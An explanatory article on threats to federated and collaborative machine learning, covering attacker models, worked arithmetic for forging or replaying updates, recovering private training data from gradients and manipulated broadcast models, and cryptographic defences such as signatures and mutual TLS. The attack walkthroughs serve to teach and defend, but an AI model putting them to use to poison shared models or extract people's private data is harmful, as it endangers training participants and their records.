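# Untrustworthy workers and tampered communication in collaborative machine learning

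## What are the root, the workers and the channel, and who might attack them?

In collaborative machine learning, several machines train one model. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. People spread this work over many machines mainly because the job may be too big for one computer, or because the examples may sit on phones, or in hospitals and banks that cannot hand them over. *Collaborative Machine Learning*, a survey by Wang, Pal and colleagues (2022), calls the coordinating machine the root agent and its helpers worker agents, or root and workers for short. The channel is the network path over which any two of these machines exchange messages.

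The root relies entirely on the messages it receives. It cannot directly observe a worker's training, and in many systems it cannot access the worker's data either. It builds the next version of the model from numbers that arrive over a network. A worker can send wrong numbers, or somebody can change them on the way, and the root combines them in the same way in either case.

### One round of federated averaging

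McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name federated learning for training that leaves the examples on the devices that hold them. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe their algorithm, federated averaging, as the most widely used way of combining the workers' results. It runs in rounds:

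1. The root selects some of the available workers.
2. It sends each of them the current model, known as the broadcast model.
3. Each worker trains this model on its own examples. For one small batch of examples after another, it computes the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error.
4. Each worker sends back its update, the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received.
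5. The root averages the updates, counting workers with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the model.

Write wₜ for the weights of the broadcast model in round t, Δₖ for the update from worker k, and nₖ for the number of examples on which that worker trained. The new model is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (Σ nₖΔₖ) / (Σ nₖ)

where both sums run over the workers that reported in the round. Suppose that three workers with 100, 100 and 800 examples report changes of +0.2, +0.4 and −0.1 to one particular weight. The average is (20 + 40 − 80) / 1,000 = −0.02, so the weight goes down slightly. If someone turns the third worker's −0.1 into +0.1, the average becomes +0.14 and the weight goes up.

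McMahan and colleagues average the workers' complete models instead of the changes, which gives the same result because all the workers start from the same broadcast model. Their printed formula sums over every worker, selected or not. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives the version that Google runs on Android phones, which sums over only the phones that reported. Each phone also reports its own nₖ, so the root accepts even the weight of a phone's contribution without checking it.

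The same paper describes a model for predicting the next word on Google's phone keyboard. It had about 1.4 million weights and needed 3,000 rounds over five days, with data from 1.5 million users. Between 6 and 10 percent of phones dropped out on average, so the root typically invited 130 percent of the number it needed and continued without the late ones. Missing messages are therefore routine. McMahan and colleagues mentioned workers that never respond or that send corrupted updates, but left these problems outside the scope of their paper.

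### Three ways of connecting the machines

In this arrangement, the workers communicate only with the root. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) further divides it by type of worker. A consortium of organisations has perhaps 2 to 100 workers, each with a known identity and history. A group of phones may number in the billions, and most take part in a given task only once, so the root has no past behaviour to compare with a suspicious update. However, a single bad worker may hardly matter among thousands of phones, though it can do great damage in a group of ten hospitals.

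A second arrangement has no root. Each worker trains for a step, exchanges weights with a few neighbours and averages its own weights with theirs. There is no single current model, but a well-designed procedure gradually brings the workers' separate copies into agreement. Each worker combines what its neighbours send, as the root did for all the workers, and faces the same risk from what it receives. Avent and colleagues point out that a central authority may still choose the model and the algorithm, in which case the workers still have to trust it to some degree.

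Pipeline-parallel training splits the model's layers among the workers. The first worker passes its intermediate results to the second, and so on to the last, where the system measures the error. Gradients then travel back along the chain so that each worker can adjust its own layers. Wang and colleagues call the wider family of methods model parallelism, as opposed to data parallelism, where each worker trains a copy of the same model on different data. Nothing is averaged within a chain, so the next worker computes directly on whatever the previous one sent.

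### What crosses the channel

Bonawitz and colleagues describe Google's system in enough detail to list the messages that phones send to the root. A phone first announces that it is ready to work on a particular learning problem. Android's remote attestation supplies evidence that the phone and its app are genuine. After training, the phone sends its update, the update's weight, and metrics such as the model's accuracy on local data. It also sends logs of its memory use, errors, phone model and software version. If the system uses secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the root learn only the sum of the updates, the phones also exchange key material through the root.

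If the root does not need a phone, it tells the phone to reconnect later. Otherwise, it sends the phone the broadcast model and a plan. The plan is a program, about as large as the model, that contains the computation to run, the criteria for choosing examples from the phone's store, and the number of passes over them. After the phone reports, the root tells it when to reconnect.

Control commands and code deserve as much protection as the numbers, and arguably more. Altering one update corrupts one contribution to an average, but an attacker who alters a plan can decide what a worker computes and which of its stored examples it uses. Google's engineers accept a plan only if it comes from peer-reviewed code and passes a series of tests. Those checks happen before the plan leaves the root, so its safety after that depends on the channel. Bonawitz and colleagues state that their system encrypts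 all network traffic.

Without a root, neighbours exchange weights with each other. In a pipeline, workers pass intermediate results forward and gradients back for every batch of examples, so they send messages far more often than workers that send one update per round.

### Four attackers and five properties

Five properties make a message trustworthy. Confidentiality means that only the intended receiver can read it. Integrity means that nobody changed it after it was sent, and authenticity means that it comes from the machine named as its sender. Freshness means that it belongs to the present exchange and is not a replay of an earlier one. Availability means that it arrives in time to be used. Any of these can fail while others hold. For example, an update replayed from last week may be unaltered and have a valid signature, but still move the model in the wrong direction because the worker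 computed it from older weights.

A passive eavesdropper only reads the messages on the channel. A man in the middle can also alter, inject, replay or drop messages while the connection still appears direct to each end. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a paper on driver monitoring, treats these as two modes of one network attacker, who either stores the intercepted traffic or replaces updates before forwarding them.

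A malicious worker holds valid credentials and deliberately sends false results. Many papers use the term "Byzantine" for workers that may send anything. Avent and colleagues add that such a worker can inspect every model it receives from the root.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of dishonest root. A passive root follows the protocol and studies the gradients that workers send back. An active root first changes the weights of the model it broadcasts, in order to extract more of the workers' private data from their replies. The active attack relies on workers applying the model they receive without verifying it (*No More Guessing*, 2026). Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* that most work assumes the root is trustworthy, but that an outsider may hijack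 it during training.

| Attacker | Confidentiality | Integrity | Authenticity | Freshness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive eavesdropper | Reads models and updates | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| Man in the middle | Reads models and updates | Alters messages in either direction | Injects messages under another machine's name | Replays old messages | Drops or delays messages |
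| Malicious worker | Studies the broadcast models for traces of others' data | Sends false updates, which arrive unaltered | Enters under several names | Resends old work as new | Stops reporting |
| Dishonest root | Reads individual updates, unless secure aggregation hides them | Sends a manipulated model or plan | Invents workers | Sends an old model as the current one | Excludes workers or abandons rounds |

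In this table, "integrity" can refer to a message or to the model. A man in the middle breaks the integrity of a message, which a test can reveal. A malicious worker attacks the integrity of the model with an update that passes any test of who sent it and whether it changed on the way. *Thermo-FL* (2026) distinguishes workers that manipulate updates before transmission from outsiders who tamper with honest updates in transit, for instance over unsecured wireless links. Both deliver a corrupted update to the root, and they may be indistinguishable by the averaging step.

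Few papers consider all four attackers at once. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), on combining updates so that a few false ones do little harm, assumes an honest root and places every attacker among the workers. The table of threats in Avent and colleagues covers the workers, the root, the analysts who see the trained models and the users of the finished product, but not the network between them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does include outsiders who intercept communication. A defence that works under one set of assumptions may give no protection under another.

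Three terms for attacks recur in the literature. Poisoning corrupts a model through false training data or false updates. A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes the model err on inputs the attacker chooses while it performs well on the rest, as when an image classifier labels green cars as birds. In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many identities to gain more influence than a single participant should have. Malicious workers are not the only ones who can carry out these attacks. A man in the middle can poison a model by altering honest updates, and Avent and colleagues warn that a dishonest root could simulate many fake workers.

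### The claim of Wang and colleagues

In a survey that appeared online in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in May 2022, Wang and colleagues argue that attacks on communication can be handled with "standard techniques", such as message encryption and worker authentication. They write that attacks by insiders, meaning malicious or compromised workers, "can be much more difficult to tackle". The following sections test this claim.

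The claim is reasonable on its face. Encryption and authentication are mature, and they shut out an attacker who has no keys. A malicious worker has keys, and a root without access to the training data has little to check an update against. Wang and colleagues support the half of the claim about workers with experiments from the literature. In one, users sent masked data to a central classifier, and an attacker who poisoned 10 percent of the training data caused misclassification with a 99 percent success rate. They cover the half about the channel in part of one sentence, without a citation.

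That half looks less secure on inspection. The examples include authenticating the workers but not the root, although workers run code that the root sends them. Authenticating workers is also harder when they are meant to be anonymous. McMahan and colleagues counted it as an advantage that averaging does not require knowing the source of an update, so updates could travel through an anonymising network such as Tor. Bonawitz and colleagues also wanted phones to take part anonymously, which ruled out checking a user's identity, so they turned to attestation of the device instead. Encryption also does not ensure that a message arrives. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) assumes encrypted channels and still finds that an attacker who drops the traffic of carefully selected workers can significantly reduce a model's accuracy for a target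 group. Wang and colleagues list lost messages among the open problems of training on mobile devices, but as an obstacle to fast and accurate training rather than as an attack.

Wang and colleagues also limit their survey's claim by assuming that only the root knows the model it uses to integrate the workers' results, and that this model has no vulnerabilities. Their discussion of robustness therefore focuses on problems with the workers and the channel. They consider a dishonest root only later, in discussing privacy, where the root follows the protocol but is curious about the data.

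The survey also assumes that workers are honest in some respects. It classifies situations by whether root and worker share the required capabilities of the worker's model, its structure, its training data and its test data, which gives 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues assume that both sides keep any agreement to share these things, so a worker that has agreed to train on certain data does so. They concede that the classification would otherwise mean little. They also assume that the root accepts a worker's model only after it passes a set of tests, and that a worker which runs those tests itself reports the results truthfully. But a worker that deliberately sends false updates has no evident reason to be honest about its test results, so the insider problem may be even harder than they describe.

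## What can an attacker do when the channel has no protection?

If a channel has no encryption, anyone on the path between a worker and the root can read the messages between them. If it also lacks authentication and integrity checks, they can change the messages without either end noticing. Severi and colleagues list several ways to get onto the path: compromised routers and computers, attacks on transport protocols, and BGP hijacking, in which false route announcements divert internet traffic through the attacker's network. Raj P V and colleagues link the exposure to how often the root and workers communicate, since every round adds more messages to intercept.

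Decoding captured traffic takes little skill when it is unencrypted. Shen and Xue (2021), in *An Experiment Study on Federated Learning Testbed*, recorded the messages of PySyft, a Python library for federated learning, while a root and two workers trained a model to guess the language of a surname. PySyft packed each model into bytes using public formats and sent it unencrypted. The captured bytes matched what the root received, and PySyft's own unpacking function turned them back into a model. The system sent the 330-kilobyte model about 10,000 times in each direction per worker, so an eavesdropper would have had many chances to capture it. However, all the traffic in this test stayed inside one computer.

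Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, did something similar with Flower, an open-source framework, on a wireless network of small computers standing in for drones. They first captured their own traffic with encryption off and wrote a decoder that recovered the weights of one layer. After they turned encryption on, they could no longer read the weights without the session keys.

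### Altering an update

Plain averaging puts no limit on how far one message can move the result. Suppose that n workers count equally, and write S for the sum of all their updates except one. If the attacker replaces the remaining update with x, the root computes (S + x) / n. To make this equal a chosen value a, the attacker sends

x = n·a − S

Suppose ten workers each send the root a change of +0.1 to a weight, and an attacker who can replace one of these updates wants the average to be −1. The other nine updates add up to 0.9, so the attacker sends 10(−1) − 0.9 = −10.9, and the root computes an average of −10/10 = −1. The attacker can give the root any model in a single round by repeating this calculation for every weight.

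The attacker needs to know or estimate S. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey, notes that a malicious worker with access to the other workers' updates could easily replace the model. Workers normally lack that access, but a man in the middle close to the root can see every update arrive. An attacker on a single worker's connection can work out the previous round's S, because two successive broadcast models differ by the average update. According to the same survey, workers' updates change less from round to round as training converges, so the old value becomes a good estimate of the new one.

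Even a poor estimate of the other workers' values is enough, because the root divides the error by n. For example, an attacker who ignores the other nine workers and sends −10 gets an average of −0.91.

The forged update in this example is 109 times as large as an honest one, so it is easy to spot. Li and colleagues report that scaling up a malicious update works well against plain averaging but is too crude when the root limits the size of updates. On an unprotected channel, the attacker can also forge the number of examples that a worker reports. If all ten workers have 100 examples each, changing one worker's count to 9,900 and its update to −1.1 gives a weighted average of (90 − 10,890) / 10,800 = −1. The forged update is then only eleven times as large as an honest one, although a root that keeps records would detect the changed count.

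Workers that exchange weights without a root have the same problem. The textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) notes that an attacker who controls some of the links can directly alter the weights one worker sends to another. The receiving worker averages the false values into its own model and passes the result on in the next exchange.

An attacker who only wants to do damage needs none of this arithmetic. Castiglione, Loia and colleagues, in *PQ-FLCom* (2026), trained image classifiers in Flower and added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to every weight in some of the models that workers returned. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and which they divided unevenly among the workers. The table gives the average accuracy over training.

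| Workers whose messages were altered in each round | CIFAR-10, 10 workers | Tiny ImageNet, 75 workers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 75% |
| 30 percent | 60.6% | 16% |
| All | 27.3% | 0.77% |

Random noise is a fairly mild attack, because errors in different messages partly cancel out in the average. Castiglione and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the weights and multiplying them by five. With 30 percent of the workers affected, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet ended at 0.31 percent, no better than guessing. They simulated the man in the middle with code that changed the messages just before the root averaged them, so the experiment measures the harm that altered messages do but does not measure how hard it is to alter them on a network.

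### Reading an update

An update contains no training examples, but an eavesdropper can sometimes calculate them from it. The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input. A neuron multiplies the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and gets

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The model's error changes with z at a rate δ. Changing the weight w₁ affects z in proportion to x₁, so the gradient for w₁ is δx₁, and likewise for the other weights. Changing the bias changes z by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient removes δ and leaves the input. For instance, if the weight gradient is (1, 2) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the input was (2, 4).

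The method also works on an update made in one training step, because the step multiplies both gradients by the same number. If workers return complete models, the eavesdropper first subtracts the broadcast model, which was sent over the same channel. The method requires the neuron to respond to the example. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever z is negative. The neuron's gradients are then also zero, so the eavesdropper can't do the division.

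Workers usually train on batches of examples and average the gradients before anyone sees them, which makes recovery harder. Suppose the batch also contains the input (6, 0), with a bias gradient of 1.5 and a weight gradient of (9, 0). Together the two examples give a weight gradient of (10, 2) and a bias gradient of 2. Dividing the first by the second now yields (5, 1), a blend of the two inputs that matches neither.

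*Fidel* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2021), an early study of this attack, showed that batches give only partial protection. In a small batch, some neurons respond to only one example, and their gradients still reveal that example cleanly. The attack recovered on average 20 of a worker's 30 private images from one update to a fully connected network, in tests on standard datasets of digits and photographs. Image models often begin with convolutional layers, which pick out local features, and division then recovers only the output of those layers. Enthoven and Al-Ars trained a second network on similar pictures to turn this output back into images, and recovered more than 13 out of 20. They called basic federated learning "fundamentally unsafe" against a man in the middle as well as the server, since the attacker only has to read the updates, not change them. Their experiments used simulated workers.

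When division fails, an attacker can search for the examples. The attacker starts with random inputs, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts the inputs until that gradient matches the captured one. Li and colleagues report that early versions of this method got worse with batches of more than eight images, and that a 2021 refinement reached 48. According to *No More Guessing*, exact methods for passive readers have since worked on batches of up to 200, but only when the batch has fewer examples than each example has features. Tables of personal records rarely meet that condition, since they often have thousands of rows and only a few columns.

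### Altering the broadcast model

An attacker who can change messages can get around the batch problem by rewriting the model on its way to the worker so that the worker's reply will be easier to decode. The attacker then doesn't have to wait for a revealing update.

Much of the literature attributes this attack to a dishonest root. Like the root, a man in the middle who controls both directions of an unprotected connection can choose the weights a worker receives and see the resulting update. He can also replace the worker's reply with a plausible forgery, so that the root never receives the update computed from the weights he chose.

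In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), the server makes a small change to the model that lets it recover exact copies of users' text or images. It must otherwise follow the protocol, so a man in the middle has everything needed for the same attack. The attack inserts a layer whose neurons all measure the same simple property of an image, such as its average brightness, but with different thresholds. Two neighbouring neurons respond to the same images except for those whose brightness lies between their thresholds. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's removes the contribution of the shared images. If a single image remains, division recovers it as before.

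*No More Guessing*, published in April 2026, does this without adding a layer. The attacker gives all the neurons in the model's existing first layer the same weights but different biases, which divides the possible inputs into slices. The attacker also sets the later layers so that each neuron affects the output in a fixed proportion, and the contributions of shared records cancel exactly. Over several rounds, the attacker divides any slice that still seems to hold more than one record.

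The attacker can test whether the attack has separated the records, which matters because a blend of several people's records can look as plausible as a real one. In every round, the attacker redraws the weights of the last layer at random, which changes the proportions in which records sharing a slice are mixed. After splitting a slice, the attacker checks whether its old gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the new, smaller slices. The check passes if every new slice holds at most one record. If two records still share a slice, the check fails with probability 1 because their proportions have changed, provided the records in the slice are linearly independent.

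In simulations with 2,048 census records from California, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, including both the features and the income that the model was learning to predict, and certified them all in the twelfth. The best earlier method took 20 rounds, even with a setting that an attacker would not know in practice. These results assume that the worker applies the model without checking it and computes one gradient on all its records, and that the attacker knows the data's upper and lower limits. When workers took several local training steps, as they do in federated averaging, the attack recovered about 25 to 84 percent of 1,024 records after 30 rounds, along with some false ones.

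A man in the middle would have to stay on the same worker's connection for all those rounds. Phones are poor targets because they rarely return to the same task. A hospital that contributes the same patient records in every round is a much better target.

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that researchers have overstated the danger of manipulated models, because an attack cannot both recover a lot of data and stay hidden. Inserted layers are the easiest to defeat, because the standard functions for loading weights either report an error or ignore the layer if the worker's own copy of the model lacks it. Some attacks make the convolutional layers pass an image through unchanged, which a worker can detect by inspecting the weights.

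The hardest attack to spot was SEER, from 2024. It trains the manipulated weights together with a secret decoder and can extract one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li point out that SEER relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch, and that many newer models have dropped this technique. They add that several local training steps would overwrite the manipulation.

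Part of this argument depends on the worker having a trustworthy copy of the program. If the root also sends the program, as Google's does, an attacker on an unprotected channel could alter both the program and the model so that an inserted layer no longer causes a mismatch.

Wang and Li also designed a check that a worker can run before it trains. The worker takes five trial steps on 128 of its examples and records statistics, such as the mean, spread and largest value, for the weights in the layers that attackers usually target. It also monitors the outputs of any batch normalisation layers. If one of these figures moves abnormally far from its earlier values, the worker skips the round. The check works the same way whether the root or someone on the channel changed the model.

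The check took less than a second, though this was on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. An honest model's scores stayed below 4,000 during training, while a model manipulated by a published attack scored almost 100 billion on some measures. Wang and Li report detection scores for only that attack, so the claim that the check covers every known attack needs more testing.

*No More Guessing* appeared ten months later and somewhat weakens Wang and Li's case. The attack adds no layer, does not rely on batch normalisation, and still recovers many records after several local steps. But it fills the first layer with identical sets of weights, which a worker could easily notice. Wang and Li may be right that workers can catch such attacks, but this only protects workers that check for them.

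### Replaying old messages

An attacker can also record a genuine message and send it again later. Suppose ten workers agree that the best value for a weight is 1, and each sends an update equal to 0.4 times the remaining distance. In the first round the weight is 0, so each sends +0.4. By the time the weight reaches 1, the honest updates have shrunk to zero, so replaying the first-round messages in their place would push the weight past 1.

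If the attacker now replaces one worker's message with its old +0.4 in every round, the weight rises to about 1.11, where corrections from the other nine workers balance the false one. If workers return complete models instead, the recorded message gives the weight as 0.4, and repeating it pulls the weight back to about 0.87. The attacker can cause similar trouble by replaying an old broadcast model to a worker, which then trains honestly from outdated weights and returns an update that no longer fits the current model.

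Castiglione and colleagues warn that replayed updates could make a model regress, but they did not test this. An attacker who can write any message gains little from replay. Replay is more useful when the attacker can neither read nor forge messages, but nothing in the messages ties them to a particular round.

### Impersonating workers and the root

Without authentication, only the name in a message identifies the worker that sent it, so an attacker can take over an existing worker's name or invent new ones. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which two fake workers, trained on wrongly labelled data, were enough to make the shared model classify a handwritten 1 as a 7. Fake workers can train on identical, different or synthetic data, so their updates do not have to look alike.

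Extra identities also make each false message less conspicuous. If ten honest workers send +0.1, thirty fake ones can bring the average to −1 by sending about −1.37 each, whereas a single forged message had to be −10.9. The fake workers are also in the majority, which undermines any defence that trusts what most workers report. If the root selects only some workers for a round, extra identities improve the attacker's chance of being selected.

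The attacker can also pose as the root. A worker that does not check who sent the model will train on it and return the update to the impostor. Authenticating only the workers does not prevent this.

Sabo and colleagues tested impersonation with a separate attacking machine on a real wireless network. The other experiments, on altered updates, reconstructed data or manipulated models, simulated the attacker or assumed one. The algebra behind the attacks is the same on any network, but a simulation leaves out the difficulty of rewriting large models in transit or keeping a position on the network for many rounds. The difference therefore matters most for attacks that must do either.

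The test used five small computers as workers, with both encryption and worker authentication on. The researchers gave the attacker a copy of one worker's private key, assuming that someone could extract it from a captured drone. In the second of five rounds, the attacker sent forged Wi-Fi messages that disconnected the genuine worker, which the root recorded as an ordinary dropout. In the third round, the attacker connected with the copied key. The root accepted the connection, sent the model, and included the attacker's updates in rounds four and five.

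When the attacker tried to connect while the genuine worker was still online, the root rejected the connection because Flower allows only one active session per key. The model's training error kept falling after the attacker did join, so the experiment shows that an attacker can enter the group, but not that it can damage the model. The attack was also harder than it would be on an unprotected channel, where the attacker would not have needed the key.

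## How do authentication and integrity checks stop tampering?

An attacker can alter an update sent over an unprotected channel, and the root cannot tell the altered numbers from the original ones. To make changes detectable, the sender usually calculates a short value from the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This stops an attacker only if the attacker cannot calculate the value too.

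### Checksums, authentication codes and signatures

A checksum is the simplest value of this kind. For example, a worker could add up all the bytes in its update and send the total with it. If interference on the line changes a byte, the total no longer matches and the root asks for the message again. But many different messages have the same total, so someone could tamper with the update without changing the total by raising one byte by 1 and lowering another by 1.

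A cryptographic hash function makes it practically impossible to find two messages with the same hash. SHA-256, a common one, turns a message of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody has published two messages that produce the same result. But the function is public and uses no secret, so a man in the middle who changes an update from +0.1 to −10.9 can hash the forged update and replace the old hash with the new one. A hash alone only helps if the receiver gets it by a route the attacker doesn't control.

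A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Suppose that a worker and the root share the secret numbers a = 4 and b = 9, and the worker wants to send the message m = 7. It calculates a tag:

tag = a·m + b mod 23

Here "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. Since 4 × 7 + 9 = 37, the tag is 14. An attacker who wants to change the message to 8 needs the tag 18, which is the old tag plus a. But the message 7 and tag 14 fit all 23 possible values of a equally well, so the attacker can only guess, with a 1 in 23 chance of being right. The worker and root need new secrets for every message in this toy scheme, because an attacker could work out the secrets from two tags made with them. Practical schemes can safely reuse one key for many messages, and their tags are usually at least 128 bits long, which makes guessing impractical.

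A sender creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. If the hash of a worker's update is 4, the worker calculates the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. Anyone can check that 16³ mod 33 = 4, but signing a different hash requires the private key. An attacker could find that key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly shown how to factor one that large.

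Authentication codes and signatures both reveal a changed message, but only a signature gives an outsider evidence of who sent it. The root holds the same authentication key as the worker, so it could have made any of the worker's codes itself. If all the workers share one key, each can also impersonate the rest. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by a European standards organisation, argues that collaborative training needs such evidence, because a malicious worker could otherwise deny having sent its false updates. Even with signatures, a worker can still claim that somebody stole its key.

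Authentication codes are much faster to calculate than signatures. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections, therefore uses signatures when a connection opens and codes for the traffic that follows. Before using the codes, the two ends must agree on a secret key over a channel that others can read.

### Agreeing on a key

Diffie–Hellman key exchange solves this problem with powers and remainders. Everyone, including the attacker, knows a prime number p and a base g. With p = 23 and g = 5, the exchange runs as follows:

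1. The worker chooses the secret 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
2. The root chooses the secret 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
3. The worker raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, 19⁶ mod 23 = 2.
4. The root does the same, 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both get the key 2 because both calculated 5 to the power 6 × 15. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but needs one of the secrets to calculate the key. With such small numbers, the eavesdropper could find a secret by trying every possible power, but with a prime of several hundred digits, no known method is fast enough on today's computers.

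A man in the middle with his own secret, 3, intercepts the 8 and the 19 and sends both ends 5³ mod 23 = 10 instead. The worker calculates the key as 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, and the attacker gets the same key from the worker's number, 8³ mod 23 = 6. The root calculates its key as 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5, and the attacker gets that key from the root's number, 19³ mod 23 = 5.

The attacker now shares key 6 with the worker and key 5 with the root. He decrypts each update with one key, changes it, and encrypts it with the other, adding a new authentication code. Both sides receive correctly encrypted messages with valid codes. The key exchange protects against someone who only listens, but it doesn't verify the identity of either side.

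### Certificates and mutual TLS

The attack works because the worker can't check which machine sent the 10. If the root signs its number and the worker knows the root's real public key, the worker can reject the attacker's number. The worker learns this key from a certificate, a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. A certificate authority signs the statement, and the worker has the authority's public key from the start.

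When a connection opens, the root sends its certificate and signs everything the two ends have exchanged so far. The attacker can copy the certificate, which is public, but he cannot sign his 10 with the root's private key. Forwarding the genuine 19 doesn't help him, because he doesn't know the secret used to compute it. If he changes the worker's 8 on its way to the root, the root signs a record containing the wrong number, and the worker notices. He can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection either, because the worker picks a new secret each time.

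In one-sided TLS, which most websites use, only the server, here the root, proves its identity. This keeps a man in the middle out of an honest worker's connection in both directions, because he cannot pose as the root. But the root can't verify who is on the other end, so an attacker can open his own connection and claim to be worker 7. Mutual TLS prevents this by making the worker present a certificate and sign the exchange too.

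When workers connect to each other without a root, each one both opens and receives connections. P2PFL, a library for this kind of training, gives every worker two certificates and requires both ends of a connection to identify themselves (P2PFL, *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*). However, a certificate does not prove that its holder is honest. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) makes this point about the root, which may misuse messages that reach it securely.

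All of this depends on certificate authorities certifying only true names. Web browsers trust dozens of these authorities, and most can issue certificates for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. The security firm Fox-IT found that someone had used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

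An attacker can also trick a certificate authority without breaking into it. In February 2022, thieves diverted internet traffic meant for a server of the South Korean company Kakao. An authority checked whether they controlled the server's address. Because the traffic now came to them, they passed the check and received a valid certificate. They used it to deliver altered code to users of the cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap and stole about $1.9 million. Public certificate authorities record new website certificates in open logs, so website owners can look for ones they never requested.

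Federated learning projects often create their own certificate authority. If workers trust only that authority, mistakes by public ones cannot affect them. But anyone who steals its private key can impersonate the root and every worker, and the false certificates would not appear in any public log. Workers also need to start with a genuine copy of the authority's certificate. OpenFL's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* warns users of that framework about both points.

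### What a signed update should contain

A valid signature on the numbers alone would still allow an attacker to reuse them in the wrong place. A well-formed update therefore includes its context. If worker k trained on the broadcast model wₜ in round t, it signs

M = (k, t, H(wₜ), nₖ, Δₖ)

where H is a hash function. The payload consists of the number of examples nₖ and the change in weights Δₖ. One signature covers all the fields, so nobody can take a field from one message and put it in another.

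| Field | What the root checks | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker identity, k | The signature matches the key enrolled under this name, and the worker has not already reported in this round | Sending updates in another worker's name, or having one counted twice |
| Round number, t | It is the current round | Replaying an update from an earlier round |
| Hash of the broadcast model, H(wₜ) | It matches the model that the root sent | Giving the worker an altered or outdated model, or reusing an update from another training run |
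| Payload, nₖ and Δₖ | The signature is valid for these exact numbers | Changing the update or the example count |

Suppose an attacker records an update of +0.4 in round 1 and sends it again in round 2. The root rejects the message because it has the old round number. If the attacker changes the round number to 2, the signature no longer matches.

The hash is needed to identify the model because round numbers can repeat. After a crash, the root may go back to a saved model and run round 12 a second time. Two training runs that use the same keys will also both have a round 12.

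The hash reveals a manipulated model only after the worker has trained on it. By then, an attacker on an unencrypted channel has read the worker's reply and may have extracted private data from it. The root should therefore sign the broadcast model as well, along with the round number and any training program it sends, and the worker should check the signature before training. A worker that has seen round 12 can then refuse a replayed broadcast from round 11. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier round number to compare, so it can send the root a random number and require the root's signed message to include it.

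Receivers should check a message before they unpack it, because unpacking some formats, such as Python's widely used Pickle, can run code hidden in the message. NVIDIA FLARE, a framework for federated learning, uses a format that accepts only registered types of data, according to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*. This restriction also limits the damage if an authenticated worker sends a malicious message.

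The extra fields take up little space. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long and a signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, is 64, so with the name and round number the total is about 100 bytes. Google's keyboard model had 1.4 million weights, or 5.6 megabytes at four bytes each, so the fields would lengthen an update by about 0.002 percent. They don't protect against a malicious worker, which can fill them in correctly and sign false numbers.

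### When a protected channel is not enough

TLS protects a message only between the two ends of one connection. If a worker connects directly to the root over mutual TLS, nobody can change or replay its messages on the way. The root still has to check that each update is for the right round and model, but it doesn't need a separate signature on each update to do this. Signatures would then be useful mainly as evidence in a later dispute.

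NVIDIA describes a common arrangement in which workers connect by TLS to a proxy, which forwards their traffic to the root. The link from the proxy to the root is unencrypted, on the assumption that the organisation protects it by other means. TLS ends at the proxy, so anyone who controls the proxy can read and alter every update.

NVIDIA FLARE authenticates each message separately, but this doesn't prevent tampering. After a worker logs in, the root issues it a token and a signature, which the worker attaches to all its later messages along with its name. Because the token and signature are the same for every message, they cannot depend on the contents, so a proxy could change an update without invalidating them. NVIDIA therefore requires organisations that arrange their own connections to ensure confidentiality and integrity along the whole path.

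Flower's workers sign the current time with their private keys, as Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes ("SuperNode" is Flower's name for the program that connects a worker). The signature proves that the key's holder made a recent request, and it soon expires. It has a similar limit, though, because it does not cover the update, which TLS has to protect instead. If the worker signed the complete update, a hostile proxy could still delay or discard it but could no longer change it.

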